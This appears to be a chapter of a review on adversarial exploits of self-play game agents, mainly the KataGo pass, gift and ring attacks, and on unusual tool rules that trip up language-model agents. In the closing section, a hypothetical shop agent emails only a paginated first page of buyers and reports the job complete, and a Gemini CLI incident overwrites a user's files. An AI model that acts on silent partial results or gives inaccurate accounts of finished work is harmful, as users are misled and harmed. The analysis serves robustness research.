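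The adversary's much smaller network predicted the final scores with a typical error of less than two points, while KataGo's typical error was more than 220. Neural networks can therefore learn to score these positions. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo's network had not learned to because the positions were too unlike those in its self-play games.

Some opponents needed no training. The researchers wrote a program that played random legal moves, except that it would pass in reply to a pass if that won the game. It won every game against an older KataGo network, from about a quarter of the way through training, when that network played without search. The newest network was harder to beat, but it lost almost half its games as Black to a program that played randomly around the edge of the board. These crude programs usually won because of the bonus points for White, whereas the trained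 adversary won with either colour, often by more than 50 points.

Even a little search protects KataGo. Two passes in a row end the game, so when the search examines a pass and then a pass in reply, the program applies the scoring rules exactly instead of relying on the network's estimate. This protection fails only if the search ranks the opponent's pass too low to examine it.

The adversary also searches, so it must predict KataGo's replies. The standard version predicted them from KataGo's network alone, without search, and won only 15% of games against KataGo at 8 visits a move. A version that ran KataGo's full search to predict each reply won 88%. Even with this perfect model of KataGo, its win rate fell to 8% at 16 visits, and it could not exploit KataGo at 32 or more. The pass attack therefore never worked against KataGo at superhuman strength, which takes about 64 visits.

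### The fix and its side effects

Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo's code to forbid passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. The code judges this by a strict standard of safety defined in the published rules of KataGo (2021). A group is *pass-alive* if the opponent could not capture it even with any number of moves in a row. An area enclosed by such groups is pass-alive territory if every point in it, or every point but one, is next to one of them. The modified KataGo may pass only when it has no legal moves left outside its own pass-alive territory.

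White's stones on the small board do not meet this standard. Black could capture all of them with six unanswered moves, at d5, d4, d3, e3, e1 and d1. A human would ignore this because White would answer, but the modified program would have to keep playing and would eventually capture the stone at e4.

After the fix, the adversary lost all 1,000 games in one test and all 1,600 in another, which confirms that early passing was the only reason it had been winning. The fix weakened KataGo's ordinary play only slightly. The modified version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original when neither side searched and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits.

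But it created a new weakness. In a standoff called *seki*, each player has stones that the other could capture, but whoever moves first in that part of the board loses out. The correct move is often to pass, which the modified program is not always allowed to do. In one position from Wang and colleagues, the original KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points. The modified version has to play into the standoff, where it loses its stones, and it loses the game by 25.5 points. One adversary learned to set up such positions consistently. It beat the modified program this way but lost to the original.

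Normally a player can ignore whether passing is compulsory, optional or forbidden, because there is nearly always a useful move to make. The patch fixed one rare situation in which KataGo chose wrongly but created another in which it had no choice. It also makes the program annoying for people to play against, because it keeps playing when a game is clearly over. A second round of attacks, against the patched program, produced the adversary that captures circular groups, which does not depend on passing.

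Passing continued to cause occasional problems in KataGo itself. KataGo's release notes, *Various bugfixes for search and training*, list a change that made the search account better for whether the rules require players to capture dead stones before the end of the game. The same release added a "crude hack" for positions where exploring a pass and the opponent's pass in reply kept the search from correcting a bad estimate by the network.

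### Was it only a technicality?

Many Go players were unimpressed by the pass attack. They thought KataGo had won those games, because any human opponent would have agreed that the stray stones were dead. Some even thought it had behaved well by passing, since people dislike waiting while a program captures stones that cannot escape.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues made the same objection in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022). They argued that people normally capture the dead stones before applying Tromp-Taylor scoring, and that the adversary "still loses to KataGo based on realistic judgments".

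Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had trained on the rules under which it lost, and that they had configured it to use those rules. KataGo has optional features for playing people, including one that encourages it to pass when the game seems to be over, but the researchers had switched these off. The network also receives the current ruleset as input, so it should be able to adapt its play.

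Whether KataGo really trained for these rules depends on scoring details. The matches used a modified version of Tromp-Taylor scoring that first removes enemy stones from pass-alive areas. This version is more forgiving than the original, but White would still lose on the small board because its stones are not pass-alive. KataGo also lost under the modified rules, and according to one of the attack's developers, it would have lost the published sample games under every version of area scoring it has ever supported.

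KataGo's training games use many combinations of rules, chosen at random. Wang and colleagues describe the modified Tromp-Taylor rules as at least as common as any other combination, but there are so many combinations that even the most common could be a small share of the games. David Wu, KataGo's developer, told them that this exact ruleset made up a few percent of the training data. The share is 10% to 20% counting rulesets that differ only in ways that should not matter here, such as their ko rules.

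Some of the other training games would have taught the network that passing early is harmless. Many use territory scoring, a Japanese-style system that counts captured stones instead of stones on the board. In KataGo's version, two passes begin two clean-up phases instead of ending the game, and players can capture dead stones in these phases without losing points. The same pass can therefore be harmless in one training game and lose another, and the network has to distinguish the two cases from its input.

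The modified scoring rule probably reduced practice further, because stray enemy stones in KataGo's territory no longer matter once that territory is pass-alive. Early passing is punished only when the territory is large, not yet pass-alive and full of stones that the opponent cannot save. A copy of KataGo would have little reason to create such a position, since a copy that did so would normally be losing badly.

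The critics are right that the pass attack does not show that KataGo misjudges which stones will live. Nobody who uses KataGo with normal search settings would notice the problem, and a developer who cares mainly about human users could reasonably leave it unfixed.

Wang and colleagues are right about the network. Its task was to predict the result under the rules in its input, but its prediction was off by more than 200 points and it rated victory as almost certain. The error matters even if the rule is a technicality, because agents get little practice with such rules. An automated trading system that misread an obscure settlement rule would lose money, even if its reading seemed sensible to a person.

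### Sending two, returning one

The second case concerns repetition. The basic ko rule prevents only the shortest loops, so many rulesets add a *superko* rule against longer ones. Tromp-Taylor rules use *positional superko*, which bans any repeat of an earlier board position. *Situational superko* bans a repeat only if the same player is also next to move. Tromp and Taylor prefer the positional version because it is simpler, and they say in *The game of Go* that the difference matters "only in exceedingly rare cases".

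The best-known exception has the name "sending two, returning one". The diagrams show the lower left corner of a larger board, with the edges on the left and at the bottom:

```
     Start         White a1       Black c1       White b1
2   B  B  W  W    B  B  W  W     B  B  W  W     B  B  W  W
1   .  W  .  W    W  W  .  W     .  .  B  W     .  W  .  W
    a  b  c  d    a  b  c  d     a  b  c  d     a  b  c  d
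```

White first adds a stone at a1, making a group of two with a single empty point beside it, at c1. Black plays there and captures both stones. Black's new stone now has only one empty point next to it, at b1, so White wants to play there and capture it.

If White makes that move, the board looks exactly as it did at the start, so positional superko forbids it. Situational superko allows it, because it was White's turn at the start and would now be Black's. The basic ko rule also allows it, because that rule covers only shorter loops.

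If White can recapture, the exchange only changes whose turn it is, so White has in effect passed. If White cannot recapture, Black can play at b1, which connects the stone at c1 to the others and makes the empty corner at a1 a secure eye. A black group that White was about to capture is then permanently safe if it already has one eye elsewhere.

Under positional superko, White can recapture only by first making a threat elsewhere that Black has to answer. That exchange changes the board, so the recapture no longer repeats an earlier position. White could have avoided the problem by playing at c1, which connects the stone at b1 to White's other stones, or by leaving the corner alone.

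People seldom meet this situation under positional superko. According to KataGo's rules page, the written Chinese rules appear to contain positional superko, but real tournaments often don't apply it. Many just ban sending two and returning one. In *Superko differences*, on a Go forum where he posts as lightvector, Wu asked other players for positions in which two types of superko give different results. He already knew of this one, but no others.

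### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary that exploits this shape and won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits. Its target, the strongest network of December 2023, had already been trained against circular groups for a year. Training the adversary took 6% as much computing as training that network. The researchers named this the *gift attack* because KataGo gives up two stones for no benefit.

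One game on the project's page about *Positional adversarial training* shows how the weakness develops. By move 24, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 98%. At move 206 it offers two stones for the first time, and it repeats the offer several times in different places, all without harm. But at move 263 the adversary makes an eye at the top of the board, and from then on such an offer can save a large group that should be dead.

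KataGo makes that mistake at move 344. The adversary takes the two stones, superko prevents KataGo from recapturing, and two moves later the group has its second eye. KataGo still seems to be ahead. At move 366 it makes the same mistake on the left side and falls behind for good, losing by 10.5 points. The adversary won nine of the ten randomly chosen games listed on the page, by up to 105.5 points.

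A human can also exploit the weakness, at least when KataGo hardly searches. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, won a game this way against KataGo at one visit a move. Several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never offered the stones, even though Pelrine had set up suitable positions. The researchers suspect that a gift also requires a delicate balance across the board, so that no move elsewhere looks much more valuable to KataGo and it doesn't search the local position very deeply. The trained adversary had evidently learned to produce that balance at 512 visits, although its win rate also declined as KataGo searched more.

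This may help to explain why KataGo gives the stones away, when it would gain nothing by it even without superko. If KataGo could always recapture, the exchange would amount to a pass, which does little harm when a player is far ahead and sees no urgent move. A program that did not account for superko could rate the giveaway as one of many harmless moves and choose it more or less by accident.

### A rule that was in the input but made no difference

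Wu examined the network's raw predictions for positions from the gift attack. He changed the superko rule in the input while keeping the position the same, and the predictions did not change. In symbols, let $v(s,r)$ be the true value of position $s$ under superko rule $r$, and let $\hat v(s,r)$ be the network's estimate. In the positions that matter,

$$v(s,\text{positional}) \neq v(s,\text{situational}) \quad\text{but}\quad \hat v(s,\text{positional}) \approx \hat v(s,\text{situational}).$$

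To explain the failure, Wu first says that in more than 99.9% of positions, the version of superko affects neither the value of the position nor the best move. The shape itself appears fairly often in real games, but usually after a different order of moves, so recapturing doesn't repeat an earlier position and the shape is harmless. Wu's best guess is that the network learned to treat the shape as harmless and did the same for the one order of moves where it isn't.

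The error calculation for rare rules shows that the network had little pressure to learn the exception. If the version of superko matters in fewer than one position in a thousand, ignoring it adds less than 0.004 to the network's average squared error, even with the worst possible prediction in each of those positions. The many harmless examples of the shape all train the network to evaluate it as safe.

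This is the clearest evidence so far of an agent that received a rule as input without learning to use it. In the pass attack, the network's forecasts were badly wrong, but the boards' unfamiliar appearance could have caused the error. The gift attack uses a familiar shape. Wu's test also changes only the rule, so it directly measures whether the rule affects the prediction at all. His account is informal and gives no figures, but anyone with a copy of the network could repeat the test.

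The network had a second source of information about superko, an input that marks the moves the rule currently makes illegal. But when KataGo is deciding whether to give up the two stones, the recapture isn't marked, because there is nothing to recapture yet. The mark appears only after the adversary has taken the stones, which is too late. To avoid giving them up, the network would have to combine the general superko setting with a prediction of the next two moves.

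Search can do that mechanically by playing out the gift and the capture, finding that the recapture is illegal, and continuing until the adversary makes its eye. Wu describes the problem as a blind spot only two or three moves deep, which is why more search fixes it more easily than it fixes the trouble with circular groups. At 512 visits, KataGo could certainly have searched far enough, but it seems to have used those visits on other moves because its network did not evaluate the gift as dangerous.

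After the researchers told Wu about the weakness, he found that KataGo networks older than the December 2023 one misjudged the same positions, though this adversary was less successful at steering them into those positions. Years of additional self-play had not corrected the mistake. In February 2024 he added positions from the attack to KataGo's training, and by May the adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits. That result fits his view that the network had lacked examples, but it doesn't show whether the network has learned to account for superko or only to avoid the shape.

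## Situations that self-play avoids, in Go and video games

The pass and gift attacks depend on rules that seldom matter, but KataGo's most persistent weakness involves only capture, the most basic rule of Go. It arises when a group of stones forms a large closed ring. Such rings hardly ever form in ordinary games, and KataGo often fails to detect when one is about to be captured.

### Counting round a ring

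An empty point next to a group is one of its *liberties*. This invented position shows part of a larger board:

```
6   W  W  W  W  W  W  .
5   W  B  B  B  B  W  B
4   W  B  W  W  B  .  B
3   W  B  W  .  B  W  B
2   W  B  B  B  B  W  B
1   W  W  .  W  W  W  .
    a  b  c  d  e  f  g
```

The twelve black stones in columns b to e form a ring with three liberties: c1, d3 and f4. If Black does not respond, White can capture the whole ring by playing f4, c1 and d3 in that order. Black can prevent this by playing f4 first, which connects the ring to the stones in column g, which are assumed to belong to a large, safe group. If White plays f4 first, Black will lose the ring unless it can capture some of the white stones outside.

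Posting as lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu suspects that KataGo's network evaluates such groups by a crude procedure. It would start anywhere in the group and move along it in every direction, roughly adding up liberties and eyes until it reached the end each way. If the total were high enough, the network would treat the group as safe.

This works for any group that has ends. A ring has none, so the walk keeps going round and counts the same points again. After $k$ laps round a ring with $\ell$ liberties, the count is $k\ell$. In the example, it would be 3 after one lap, 6 after two and 12 after four. A group that really had 12 liberties would be in no danger, and Black could safely play elsewhere.

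If a white stone replaces the black one at b2, the other eleven black stones still form one group with the same three liberties. But the group now has two ends, so the walk stops at 3.

Wu estimates that the procedure works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games. Even when the procedure miscounts, the group often survives. An eye is normally *false*, or worthless, if the stones around it aren't properly connected, because the opponent can capture some of them. If the group forms a ring, those stones may be connected the long way round, which makes the eye real. The network therefore gains little from learning a harder procedure that allows for rings. Rings are also so rare in professional games that Wu could not easily collect natural examples for training.

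A couple of years before anyone exploited this weakness, he had tested two other programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, and found that they also had great trouble with rings. Wang and colleagues didn't know this when they trained their second adversary, which found the weakness on its own.

### What changes when the ring breaks

Wang and colleagues tested versions of KataGo's network on three pairs of nearly identical positions. One position in each pair contained a complete ring, and in the other, they had changed or moved a stone or two so that the ring was broken or unfinished. The change made almost no difference to the game, since the same groups were alive or dead, the same player was ahead and the best move was the same. But they report that in two of the pairs, many versions of the network evaluated the two boards very differently.

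They also examined the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. In the 26th layer, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board depending on whether the ring was complete. In a control pair, where the ring was already broken, changing a stone had no such effect. Training on ring positions changed the same channels.

These tests show that the network responds to the ring itself, but they don't show that it counts anything more than once. The simplest version of Wu's hypothesis, that the network miscounts liberties, can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary code calculates liberty counts and gives them to KataGo's network as input. The walk that Wu describes also adds up eyes, which are harder to calculate, so the error may be in that count.

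The adversary's development suggests that rings are an extreme case of a wider problem. About 40% of the way through training, it could beat KataGo when KataGo played without search. It won by capturing large groups that were short of liberties, most of which were not rings. That version almost never won when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move. Later, the adversary mainly targeted rings, and those attacks eventually worked against deep search too.

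### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues trained this adversary against the version of KataGo they had patched to prevent early passing. It first played an early, weak network, then stronger ones, which searched more as training went on. Training took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, about a hundred times as much as the pass attack. The finished adversary used only 600 visits a move.

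| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The results for the original version show that the patch did not cause the weakness. The figure for 10 million visits comes from only 50 games, so it is uncertain by more than ten percentage points either way. But KataGo clearly remains vulnerable at that level of search, which takes over an hour a move on good consumer hardware.

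One of the published games shows how the attack works. Before the tenth move, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90%. At move 20, the adversary began to build a small square group that would normally be dead, and KataGo surrounded it with stones that joined up into a ring. From move 74, the adversary gradually surrounded the ring. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. According to the team's Go expert, even a player with only a few months' experience might have found that move.

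In most such games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The winning margins are large because the adversary gives up most of the board to set up the ring. The project's web page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists ten games against the patched version at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight, by 47.5 to 133.5 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points.

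This also helps explain why self-play rarely produces such rings. A copy of KataGo would rate the moves needed to set one up as very bad and choose others.

The attack also needs a large board. The adversary won only on boards of at least 12 by 12 lines, the only sizes on which it set up rings.

### Why more search doesn't solve it

Search could in principle correct the network by playing out the capture. The team's expert took ten games that KataGo had lost to an older version of the adversary and found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. KataGo chose a losing move in all ten positions with 1,600 visits, the number used in the original games, but chose a winning move in eight of them with 500,000 visits.

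The adversary then trained against opponents that searched more deeply, and its traps became longer. On average, the capture could come 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win in games against the older version of the adversary, and 8.4 moves after it when the finished version played KataGo at 10 million visits. Each additional move multiplies the number of continuations to examine. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

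Playing strength did not reliably protect networks either. Midway through training, the adversary's win rate fell against an early KataGo network that was much weaker than the others. That network made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and some happened to save the group under attack. The stronger networks used those turns to gain points elsewhere, which is normally better play.

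Wang and colleagues also constructed a position by hand that is easy for people but hard for KataGo. Black has several separate groups and wins by connecting them all. Whenever White plays between two groups, Black connects those two. Otherwise, Black can connect any pair. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games. The researchers think the position is hard because a single wrong reply loses. For instance, if Black needed 20 correct replies and found each one 97.5% of the time, it would win only about 60% of games ($0.975^{20} \approx 0.60$). The position would not arise in a real game, so an opponent could not exploit this weakness.

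### Other programs and human players

The same adversary, without further training, won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Both rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still modeled its opponent as KataGo.

Pelrine, the team's Go expert, did much better after studying the adversary's games, winning 14 of 15 games without computer help against the strongest program then available on KGS, a public Go server. Pelrine also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero too, with each program using 100,000 visits a move. Other people have since used rings to beat several more programs, including ELF OpenGo and FineArt.

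A person can adjust the plan to a new opponent, but the trained adversary relied on a model of KataGo. In a month on the same server, the adversary played more than 2,300 games against the public and ranked as a novice.

The human wins are strong evidence that the weakness doesn't depend on a particular sequence of moves or set of network weights. Retraining has helped against particular adversaries, but Tseng and colleagues still trained new ones that won with rings.

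### The 2017 Dota 2 bot

Video games have many more rules than Go, and the boundaries between those rules are less clear. In Dota 2, each player controls a hero who fights alongside *creeps*, computer-controlled soldiers that appear in waves and march towards the enemy along a fixed lane lined with defensive towers. In the one-on-one version, a player wins by killing the opposing hero twice or destroying a tower.

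OpenAI trained a bot for this version largely by self-play. In August 2017 it beat several leading professionals, one of them by ten games to none. Another, Sumail, lost six games in a row and called the bot unbeatable. OpenAI then invited players at The International, a major Dota 2 tournament, to beat the bot by any means. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that they played over 1,000 games and found three kinds of exploit.

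The first was *creep pulling*. Creeps will leave their lane to chase an enemy hero who attracts their attention. A player could wait behind the bot's outer towers and lead away each new wave of the bot's creeps, until dozens were following the player around the map. The player's own creeps then wore down the bot's tower because few of the bot's creeps were left to defend the lane.

Creeps respond to nearby heroes throughout a normal game, so this mechanic is not obscure. But it was unusual to stand in that place at that moment repeatedly. A copy of the bot probably had little reason to stand there, since it would have missed the fighting in the lane.

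The second exploit used two early items that made the player's hero much faster than the bot's. The player could get a quick first kill, and then had to use that advantage to get a second. The third exploit took more skill, and several strong players used it to kill the bot at the start of the game by landing three to five damaging spells in quick succession. Their success may have been due to an ordinary weakness in close combat rather than a gap in the bot's experience.

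OpenAI gave no count of the human wins, so the bot's failure rate against the public is unknown. Some odd tactics failed, such as one player's attempt to distract the bot with a courier, a unit that normally carries items.

### The early magic wand

A professional called Pajkatt had already beaten the bot once, during the week of the tournament, by buying a magic wand unusually early. A wand gains charges when enemies cast spells nearby, and its owner can use them to recover health. Pajkatt drew the bot into a fight it seemed likely to win, then healed with the wand and won.

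OpenAI says that the bot was generally very good at predicting who would win a fight but had never faced an opponent who bought a wand early. It had trained with a few dozen permitted item combinations, none of which included an early wand. OpenAI added one that did, and the bot beat stronger players later that week.

This is unusually clear evidence that lack of practice caused a failure, because OpenAI knew exactly which situation the bot hadn't practiced. But OpenAI also improved the bot in other ways over the same few days, so this wasn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI expected it could fix the three public exploits the same way, by adding them to training.

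Later that week, Sumail noticed that the bot had begun casting spells from outside the opponent's view. This exploited a rule that OpenAI's team hadn't known: a wand gains no charge from a spell that its owner can't see. An agent can learn a rule that its developers don't know if its practice includes situations where the rule matters.

Self-play also created and removed weaknesses by itself. One version of the bot baited its copies into attacking too aggressively by losing a lot of health at the start of each game, which looked like a fault. After further training, the copies learned to counter the bait and the problem disappeared. The creep-pulling weakness lasted because no copy was exploiting it.

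### OpenAI Five meets the public

Dota 2 is normally played by two teams of five. In April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five, its program for the team version, which won 7,215 games and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%. OpenAI concluded that nobody had found an easy exploit. Some players described weaknesses afterwards, but few teams can have used them to win.

The contrast with 2017 suggests that broader training helped. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that OpenAI Five trained against a changing selection of its earlier versions as well as its current self. Its designers also gave it detailed rewards for progress during the game. Many other things changed too, so it's unclear from this comparison how much each change contributed.

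OpenAI had also simplified the game by allowing only 17 of the more than 100 heroes and disabling items that let one player control several units at once. Many unusual situations therefore could not arise, and the win rate applies only to this restricted game.

A few days of public play is also a limited test. Go players, many of them professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited its weaknesses before 2022. The people who played OpenAI Five had much less time and no copy of the program to practise on.

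### A recent agent on a public ladder

Straka and colleagues provide the best recent evidence that simple self-play can produce an agent that is hard to beat. Their agent plays Generals.io, a strategy game in which two players expand across a grid and try to capture each other's base, seeing only the squares near their own territory. It trained for seven days on four graphics processors, playing only against the current version of itself. It then spent two months of 2026 on the game's public ladder, where it came first in all ten weekly rankings and won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games.

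The agent's regular opponents had many chances to learn its habits. One of the two highest-rated humans played it 256 times and won 67 games. The other won 18 of 50. Neither seems to have found a simple trick that always worked.

The deployed agent used an average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand rounds of training. Straka and colleagues hoped this would preserve skills against opponents that the latest version no longer met in self-play. After the early stages of training, the averaged network was on average 65 Elo points stronger than the latest one, which corresponds to winning about 59% of games between them. This comparison measures ordinary strength, so it doesn't show whether averaging also protects against unusual opponents.

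The opponents in these tests were people and programs playing to win ladder games. Unlike KataGo's adversary, none of them had trained specifically to beat a frozen copy of the agent. An earlier Generals.io agent gives some reason for caution, because its developers reported that plain self-play first led to an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit. That agent had far less training than the 2026 agent, however.

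### Trained opponents in fighting games and Pokémon

Agents have usually done much worse when researchers froze them and trained an opponent against them. *FightLadder* (2024) tested this in the fighting game Street Fighter II. It compared five ways of training agents against each other, from simple independent learning to a *league*, which includes agents trained only to exploit the others. The researchers froze the top-rated agent from each method and trained a new opponent against it until the opponent stopped improving. These opponents won between 88% and 100% of their games.

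The league's best agent on the left side of the screen had a rating of 1,682, against 1,082 for the best from independent learning. A lead of 600 Elo points means an expected score of about 97%:

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-600/400}} \approx 0.97$$

A large gain in ordinary strength gave almost no protection against the trained opponents, which beat the league's agent 94% of the time and the other agent 96% of the time. That difference is within the variation between training runs.

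People could also beat the agents with simple tactics. A defensive stance combined with well-timed low kicks worked fairly consistently. Crouching and kicking are basic moves, so the agents probably lacked practice against opponents who relied on them so heavily. However, none of these agents was close to superhuman, and the game's built-in opponent beat most of them, so some of the losses may reflect poor play.

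The same experiments appear in Zihan Ding's 2026 dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms to Foundation Models*, but they do not test newer agents.

*VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in competitive Pokémon, where each player builds a team of six creatures and brings four into battle. The paper estimates that there are about $10^{139}$ possible teams, so most combinations will never appear in training, even if every move and ability is familiar. With a single fixed team, the paper's agents could beat a professional player, but opponents trained to exploit four of the agents won almost every time. Agents also performed worse as the number of teams they had to handle increased.

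Self-play can narrow an agent's experience when the two sides can't use identical teams, a restriction the researchers tried in the same project. An agent could then learn to lose on purpose with one team and win with the other, which gives it practice at beating an opponent that isn't trying to win.

### Equal strength, unequal weakness

*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) compares two agents of about equal strength at Legends of Code and Magic, a card game designed for AI competitions, and finds that one is much easier to exploit. Each match uses a newly generated set of 120 cards, so agents can't memorise them. The 2022 champion, ByteRL, chooses its moves with a neural network and doesn't search.

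Rubin built a search agent. It considers plans for its whole turn, samples hands and decks the opponent might have, simulates the opponent's next turn, and picks the plan with the best average result. Rubin then trained attackers against frozen versions of both agents, using the same method for each.

| Agent under attack | Trained attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| ByteRL, no search | 90.1% |
| Search with 16 sampled hands | 61.9% |
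| Search with 64 sampled hands | 69.3% |

When the search agent treated all available cards as equally likely to be in the opponent's deck, it won 50.5% of its games against ByteRL. Although these games showed almost no difference between the two, the trained attacker won 21 to 28 percentage points less often against the search agent than against ByteRL, depending on how many hands the search agent sampled.

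More search made KataGo harder to exploit but never made it safe. Search probably helps because it applies the game's actual rules to each new position, while a network without search has to rely on what it learned from earlier positions.

Rubin ran only one attack on each version, so the difference between the two search settings could be chance. The search agent also knew its opponent's deck when facing the attackers. With that knowledge it won 59.6% of its games against ByteRL, so part of its resistance to attack may come from being a stronger player. The attackers' lower win rate might also mean that a searching opponent is harder to learn against, even if it has just as many weaknesses. Wang and colleagues raise the same possibility about KataGo.

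### Changing the environment instead of the opponent

In all of these cases, the adversary could only play the game, but some recent studies give it more power. *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) studies an adversary that removes legal actions from the victim's options before each decision. A poker player might be unable to raise, for instance. Unlike an ordinary opponent, an operator or a software platform could impose such a restriction.

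Kujur tested self-play agents on several small poker games and two grid games. In the largest poker game, where the agent could face 5,531 distinct decision points, it normally lost an average of 0.09 per hand. It lost 0.63 when actions disappeared at random and 3.00 when a trained adversary chose which actions to remove.

The adversary did so much damage by choosing its moments. Kujur approximates the total harm as

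$$\Delta V \approx \sum_{h} \rho(h)\,\bigl[Q(h,a^*) - Q(h,a_f)\bigr]$$

where $\rho(h)$ is the probability of reaching situation $h$, $a^*$ is the victim's best action there and $a_f$ is the action left to it. $Q$ is the expected result of each action. Removing an action does little harm if the situation hardly ever arises or if another action is nearly as good. In one of the grid games, permanently removing the move "up" made almost no difference, because the agent found another route. The trained adversary removed whichever move mattered most at each point, and the agent's average result fell from +0.70 to −0.58.

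These results reveal little about lack of practice, because the agents had lost options they needed and more experience could not replace those options. The poker agent in the largest game played 10,000 training games with actions missing, and another agent did not recover even with longer training. An agent that failed because of a neglected rule should improve with practice, as the Dota 2 bot did with the wand.

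*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) comes closer to testing rarity itself. The researchers changed only the starting state of a cooperative game, for example by leaving objects on a few counters. The rules stayed the same, and all of the starting states could arise in normal play. These small changes could seriously disrupt both agents trained by self-play and agents trained with a varied group of partners. States outside the agents' training experience seemed especially likely to cause failures, which the researchers attribute to unreasonable behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Kong and colleagues similarly found more mistakes in random Connect Four positions than in their agent's own games. In both studies, the failures did not require an opponent who understood the agent's weakness.

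## Corner cases in the tools and APIs of language-model agents

The rules of Go fit on a page and stay the same throughout a game. A language-model agent that handles a company's orders may use dozens of tools. Different people write each tool's rules and can change them at any time. The agent often encounters an unusual rule for the first time during real work.

### The tool-call loop

Before each tool call, an agent reads the task and everything that has happened so far, then chooses a tool and writes the arguments (the details of the request, such as a customer's name). This history includes earlier results, so misreading one can affect everything that follows.

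Unusual rules can enter this loop at several points:

| Step | Unusual rule | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Sending arguments | The tool ignores the part of a search filter that exceeds an undocumented limit | Results of a broader search |
| Reading a list | The tool returns only the first page | A list that looks complete |
| Reading a confirmation | The tool reports success even if the update failed | A normal confirmation |
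| Reading a value | Times are in UTC, or prices are in cents | A number that is easy to misread |
| Moving a file | If the destination folder is missing, the tool renames the file | No error |
| Deleting data | The deletion also removes the backups | A normal confirmation |

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a false confirmation, in which an airline tool acknowledges a change to a reservation without making it.

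Several programs often stand between the agent and the data. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) distinguishes the database from its API, which is the interface it offers to other programs, and from the *wrapper*, the code that turns the API into a tool for the agent. Any of these can lose information. The API may leave out a field that people can see on the database's website, or the wrapper may discard the field after the API returns it. In both cases the agent gets a valid response that lacks the field.

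Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, express the cost with the usual transition model of an environment. Let $P_0$ describe tools that behave as documented and $P_h$ the same tools with a fault or an unexpected rule. An agent with a fixed policy $\pi$ then loses

$$V^{\pi}_{P_0} - V^{\pi}_{P_h}$$

where $V$ is its expected performance. The agent can't observe directly which of the two it is facing. An out-of-date field looks like any other field, and a temporary error can look the same as a permanent one.

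A rule that seldom matters in a single call can matter quite often over a long task. If each call has an independent 1% chance of hitting a corner case, a task with $n$ calls hits at least one with probability $1-0.99^n$, which is about 10% for 10 calls and 40% for 50. Errors also feed into later steps, so failures may increase faster with task length than this formula suggests. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) reviewed 27 papers on language-model agents and concluded that failures compound nonlinearly as tasks get longer.

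### A customer list that stops at 100

Suppose a shop has sold one model of heater to 260 customers, and the manufacturer warns that some units may overheat. The shop's manager asks an agent to email a warning to every buyer and work out what share of them have reported a fault. If the share is above 5%, the agent should take the heater off sale. It should then close the case.

The agent has a customer search that returns at most 100 records, newest purchases first. When more records match, the result ends with a short code for requesting the next page, but the tool's description doesn't explain the code. Of the 100 most recent buyers, 2 have reported a fault, compared with 24 of the other 160, whose heaters are older.

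| What the agent does | What it concludes | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for buyers of the heater | There are 100 buyers | There are 260 |
| Emails them | Every buyer has a warning | 160 buyers have none |
| Counts the reported faults | 2 in 100, or 2% | 26 in 260, or 10% |
| Compares this with the 5% limit | Sales can continue | Sales should stop |
| Searches again and compares the list with the emails sent | All the names match | The second search left out the same 160 people |
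| Closes the case | The work is complete | Nobody is likely to look again |

The agent's only mistake was to treat the first page of results as the whole list. No call failed, and the search tool worked as designed. The warning therefore missed most of the buyers, and the fault rate was wrong because the newest heaters were not a representative sample. Checking the work didn't help because the check relied on the same search. A count from the sales records would have exposed the problem, and a result of exactly 100 should have raised suspicion.

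If only one search in 50 at this shop finds more than 100 customers, an agent that treats every list as complete is right 98% of the time, so practice on ordinary searches would do little to correct the habit. The exceptions are searches for the most popular products, where an incomplete list affects the most customers.

### Two incidents with first-hand accounts

In July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent, to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. Gupta reported that the agent overwrote all but one of the files and could not restore them (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1178*).

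Gupta attributed the loss to two errors in a row, according to a summary in another AI Incident Database report. The agent did not detect that its attempt to create the new folder had failed, and it then moved the files to that nonexistent folder. When the destination folder does not exist, Windows treats the destination as a new name for the file, so each file would have taken the same name and replaced the one before it. This is a user's reconstruction, not an independent investigation, but it explains why one file survived.

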